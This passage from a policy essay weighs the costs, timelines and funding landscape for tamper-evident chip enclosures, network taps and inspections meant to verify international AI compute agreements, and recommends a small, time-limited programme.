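Finally, IFP points out that the same hardware would help to protect model weights, so the work could be useful even without a treaty. This is a better argument for enclosures that erase their keys when tampered with than for tamper-evident ones, which reveal a theft only after the thief has the weights.

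### What it would cost

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a full flexHEG into four projects and estimate the labour for each:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Trustworthy guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of each computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks against the rules | 4–14 or more |
| Total | 42–92 or more |

The enclosure accounts for only about 5% to 11% of the total. If a person-year costs $300,000, it would cost $0.6 million to $3 million, compared with the $10 million to $100 million that Petrie and Aarne suggest for the whole effort. IFP proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years. It would take the technology as far as a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and industry would do the rest. (The essay's author also co-wrote the flexHEG reports, so this is not an independent endorsement.)

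The enclosure estimate is probably too low for anything a state should rely on. It covers adapting existing methods such as seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne allow more time for advances in hardware security, and a sensing mesh that copes with an accelerator's heat and cables would be one. Attack trials on real accelerators would add millions more to the cost.

Even so, these sums are small for this industry, and time is scarcer than money. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, so IFP's entire programme would cost 1% as much as the chips in one large cluster.

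### Whether it would arrive in time

Petrie and Aarne expect tamper evidence that fits existing machines to take one to three years. A full flexHEG might take two to four years if it proves easy to integrate with existing hardware. New accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development.

Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The table starts with Shavit's example of a forbidden run on 1,300 chips and reduces the computation needed by two thirds each year, the rate assumed earlier. It does not include improvements in the chips themselves.

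| Protection | Ready if work starts at the end of 2026 | Chips needed for the same capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence added to existing machines | End of 2027 to end of 2029 | 433 to 48 |
| Full flexHEG, if integration is easy | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | 144 to 16 |
| Protection built into most frontier chips | September 2030 to late 2034 | 22 to fewer than 1 |

The last figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at that rate for eight years, which may not happen. But the table suggests that built-in protection would come too late to keep a capability that exists today out of reach, because by then a cheat might need less than one rack to achieve it.

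The outlook is better if the aim is to slow the most advanced models, because their developers will probably still want the largest clusters they can get. An agreement to slow them could also come soon, now that Anthropic has postponed a training run and Amodei has proposed further delays. Governments that wanted to verify such delays in 2027 would have to use guards, cameras and ordinary seals. Better enclosures would follow if the agreement lasted.

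Past forecasts in this field have been optimistic. The 2024 memo expected compelling flexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025, but a year after that date there is no public evidence of one that meets the full security requirements. The forecast assumed a consolidated research effort, so the delay may reflect slow funding as well as technical difficulty. Frontier AI, by contrast, has advanced faster than the British research agency ARIA expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* explains that the agency moved £18 million from one part of the programme to another for this reason.

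### The least mature tools are the ones treaties need

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are deployable now. Counting operations on the chip "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature: counting on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into the hardware.

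The mature tools mostly depend on an honest operator. Software that classifies workloads, for example, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. When the operator is a rival, states would therefore have the least reason to trust the tools they could use soonest.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, it would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

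A handful of companies now control the manufacture of advanced chips, so an agreement needs the cooperation of only a few firms and governments to put new features into almost every chip. Ansari argues that this concentration is declining and thinks the opportunity could close in about the time it takes to develop the features. If development is delayed, the features may be ready too late.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are less worried about the next few years. They note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They don't expect this supply chain to disperse soon. Secret chip factories would be feasible only if much simpler chips became good enough for a violation.

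If Ansari is right, governments should ask chip makers to begin work on built-in protection immediately, but a late start might achieve very little. Enclosures for existing machines are a useful hedge because they don't need the chip maker's cooperation.

### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

#### Security companies may build it anyway

AI companies already want to protect their models from theft, and investors are funding hardware security. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for hardware and AI infrastructure, announced $25 million in new funding in March, bringing its total to over $100 million. The new funding alone is more than eight times the upper estimate for the enclosure project. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority than tamper evidence because they expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect model weights.

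IFP disagrees, and argues that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build verification hardware in time for the next wave of data centres. Part of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of customer as one. A company guarding its own models wants to keep outsiders away from its machines, while a treaty verifier needs evidence against the machines' owner, from a design that both sides can inspect. Hardware for treaty verification has hardly any market until a rule requires it.

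Nvidia's recent behaviour fits this view, since it announced compulsory location software only when Congress was close to requiring location checks. Public money would therefore do the most good on work companies are likely to neglect, such as open designs and trials in which the hardware's owner acts as the attacker.

#### Guards and cameras are quicker

Koopmanschap and Barten think tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, inspectors with continuous access, and other checks can already keep declared data centres within the rules. Their last resort is to cut power to any site the verifier cannot be sure about. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on a similar mixture. According to its notes, reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of cameras, inspectors and on-chip mechanisms.

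This is a good reason not to delay an agreement until better hardware exists. But switching machines off is expensive. Over a useful life of four years, $3 billion worth of accelerators costs about $2 million a day. If better enclosures let a verifier approve one such site a day and a half sooner, the saving would cover the $3 million spent on developing them, though not the cost of installing them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more generally that reliable monitoring lets permitted work continue, which lowers costs and makes governments more willing to join.

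Guards also need some of the same technology, because their cameras and power meters have to be sealed against tampering. These devices are small and produce little heat, so they are much easier to enclose than accelerators. Sealed versions would be a sensible first product.

#### Political will may be the real obstacle

The United States and China have no agreement for the hardware to verify. One argument against prioritizing this work is that better seals will not lead a government that wants to win the AI race to sign one, so supporting diplomats and campaigners would do more good.

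However, governments may be unwilling to make an agreement partly because they could not verify it. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether the US could pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Baker and colleagues describe the same fear in both countries, where lawmakers appear to have retreated from stricter rules to avoid falling behind.

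It is much less clear that a prototype would change anyone's mind. An early flexHEG prototype has existed since 2024 without leading to an agreement, although it was too insecure to be a fair test. Funders should probably regard the hardware as preparation for an agreement and treat any effect on political will as a bonus.

#### Hidden chips may matter more

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three tasks: tracking new chips, keeping monitored sites within the rules, and finding hidden computing capacity. They consider the third the most likely to become impossible. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips.

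Smaller data centres are harder to find. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all those below that size. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner worked hard to hide it.

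Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on monitored sites than on hidden ones. They do not recommend concentrating research on detecting hidden sites, because progress there may be harder. An extra million dollars could be more useful if spent on tamper-evident enclosures, even though detection is more neglected. But if intelligence agencies could not rule out a hidden site large enough for the violation in question, better seals on the declared machines would add very little.

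#### Weak hardware could create false confidence

A poor enclosure could be worse than none if governments relied on it. Suppose guards would catch 60% of violations and a new enclosure would independently catch 20%. Together they would catch 68%. But if officials believed the enclosure caught 90% and removed the guards, the enclosure alone would catch only 20%.

Governments could come to rely on tamper-evident hardware that attackers can defeat. This is a realistic danger because users trusted many seals and trusted execution environments that attackers later defeated cheaply. The best protection is to fund an enclosure only if there is also money to test attacks on it, and to publish the results before any government relies on it.

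### Who was funding and building it in 2026

In the most relevant philanthropic offer, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million. It sought enclosures that could be added to leading Nvidia accelerators, and teams to attack them. It also considered giving another $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would build working flexHEGs within two to three years. The call does not show what the funding produced.

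Britain's ARIA runs the largest related public programme, which is spending £49.8 million on ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely (*Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, 2026). One research track covers tamper-resistant hardware and physically unclonable functions, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* confirms that hardware security is eligible. ARIA expected to give one research centre in that track £2 million to £3 million, or about 4% to 6% of the programme. That would be enough for Petrie and Aarne's enclosure project, but the track aims to help agents trust sensors and other physical objects, so its grants may do little for treaty verification.

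ARIA planned to sign the first contracts by 12 June 2026, and projects in that track were to last 6 to 18 months, so the earliest results would be due around now. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, shows that the programme was still accepting proposals in the autumn, with a cut-off on 31 October.

ARIA's completed work includes the three flexHEG reports it commissioned in 2025. Its *Scaling Trust* lists 14 short exploratory projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and none of their titles mentions enclosures for accelerators. Its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", but that project belongs to a group exploring mathematical approaches and is probably not about physical tampering.

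TamperSec is the company working most directly on the problem. Its product is meant to stop attackers from making nanometre-scale changes to AI chips to steal weights or disable governance features. It advertised for an electronic engineer, an embedded systems engineer and someone to develop the business. The engineering work included designing the tamper-sensing layers, which suggests that the product was at an early stage.

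The network-tap proposal is also at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They point out that other companies' equipment already processes traffic that fast, so the gap is probably an engineering problem.

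Several million dollars have been available for work on enclosures, and at least one company is trying to build them, but the public results so far are mostly designs and reports. Tested hardware is scarce, and another general survey of the options would do little to change that.

### The best use of the next engineer or dollar

| Work | What a first grant could buy | Published estimate | What would make it a poor investment |
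|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection planning | Repair data, mock inspections and rules for alarms | None | No access to real data centres |
| Tamper evidence for existing machines | Adapted seals and cameras, then attack trials | 2–10 person-years | Attackers can reclose the enclosure without a trace |
| Network taps | A gateway for one AI server | A small team for a few months | The building has too many other ways out |
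| Tamper-responsive enclosures | Sensors and key erasure for hot, high-speed hardware | No separate figure | Companies build them anyway, or false alarms destroy too many chips |

Inspection planning should come first because it is cheap and determines what the other projects have to achieve. Petrie and Aarne would begin the enclosure project by studying how data centres are secured and maintained. Engineers should know how often technicians open trays before they design a seal, since a simple one may be enough if records show that technicians rarely need to. Planning would also be useful under almost any agreement, including one that relied entirely on guards.

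Tamper-evident enclosures for existing machines and a network-tap demonstration are good candidates for the next few million dollars of funding, and funders don't have to choose between them. Cankaya and colleagues think a single AI server, a gateway built from reprogrammable chips and a second server for checking would make a representative demonstration. Taps need a guarded building and tamper-evident cases, so better enclosures would help taps too. A funder who could afford only one should probably choose the taps if guards can stay on site, and the enclosures if inspectors can only visit.

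The case for tamper-responsive enclosures depends on which attackers matter. The goal in the 2024 memo is to leave no technically viable way around the hardware's checks, because penalties would come too late if a violation caused a catastrophe. Longview Philanthropy is less ambitious. It thinks ordinary companies can be checked without special hardware and openly hostile states probably cannot be stopped, so it sees covert adversaries as the "sweet spot". Tamper evidence is designed for those adversaries, and it is cheaper and quicker to develop than tamper-responsive enclosures. Petrie and Aarne suggest making protection against openly hostile states a separate project, perhaps run by a government with access to classified research.

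Other kinds of technical work may deserve more money than any of these. The 2022 post's list now includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Developers can use both immediately, and the US laws under discussion depend heavily on evaluations. A machine-learning researcher would probably do more good in those areas than by learning to design seals. A specialist in hardware security is probably more useful working on enclosures, because those skills are rare and of little help in evaluating a model.

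On this evidence, tamper-evident hardware deserves a small, time-limited programme but not a dominant share of the field's money. About $3 million could pay for an adapted enclosure, and a first attack trial on dummy trays would need additional money. If inspectors caught most of the tampering, trials on working accelerators would be worth funding. If attackers could still reclose the trays undetected after one or two redesigns, the remaining money should go to guarded buildings and network taps.
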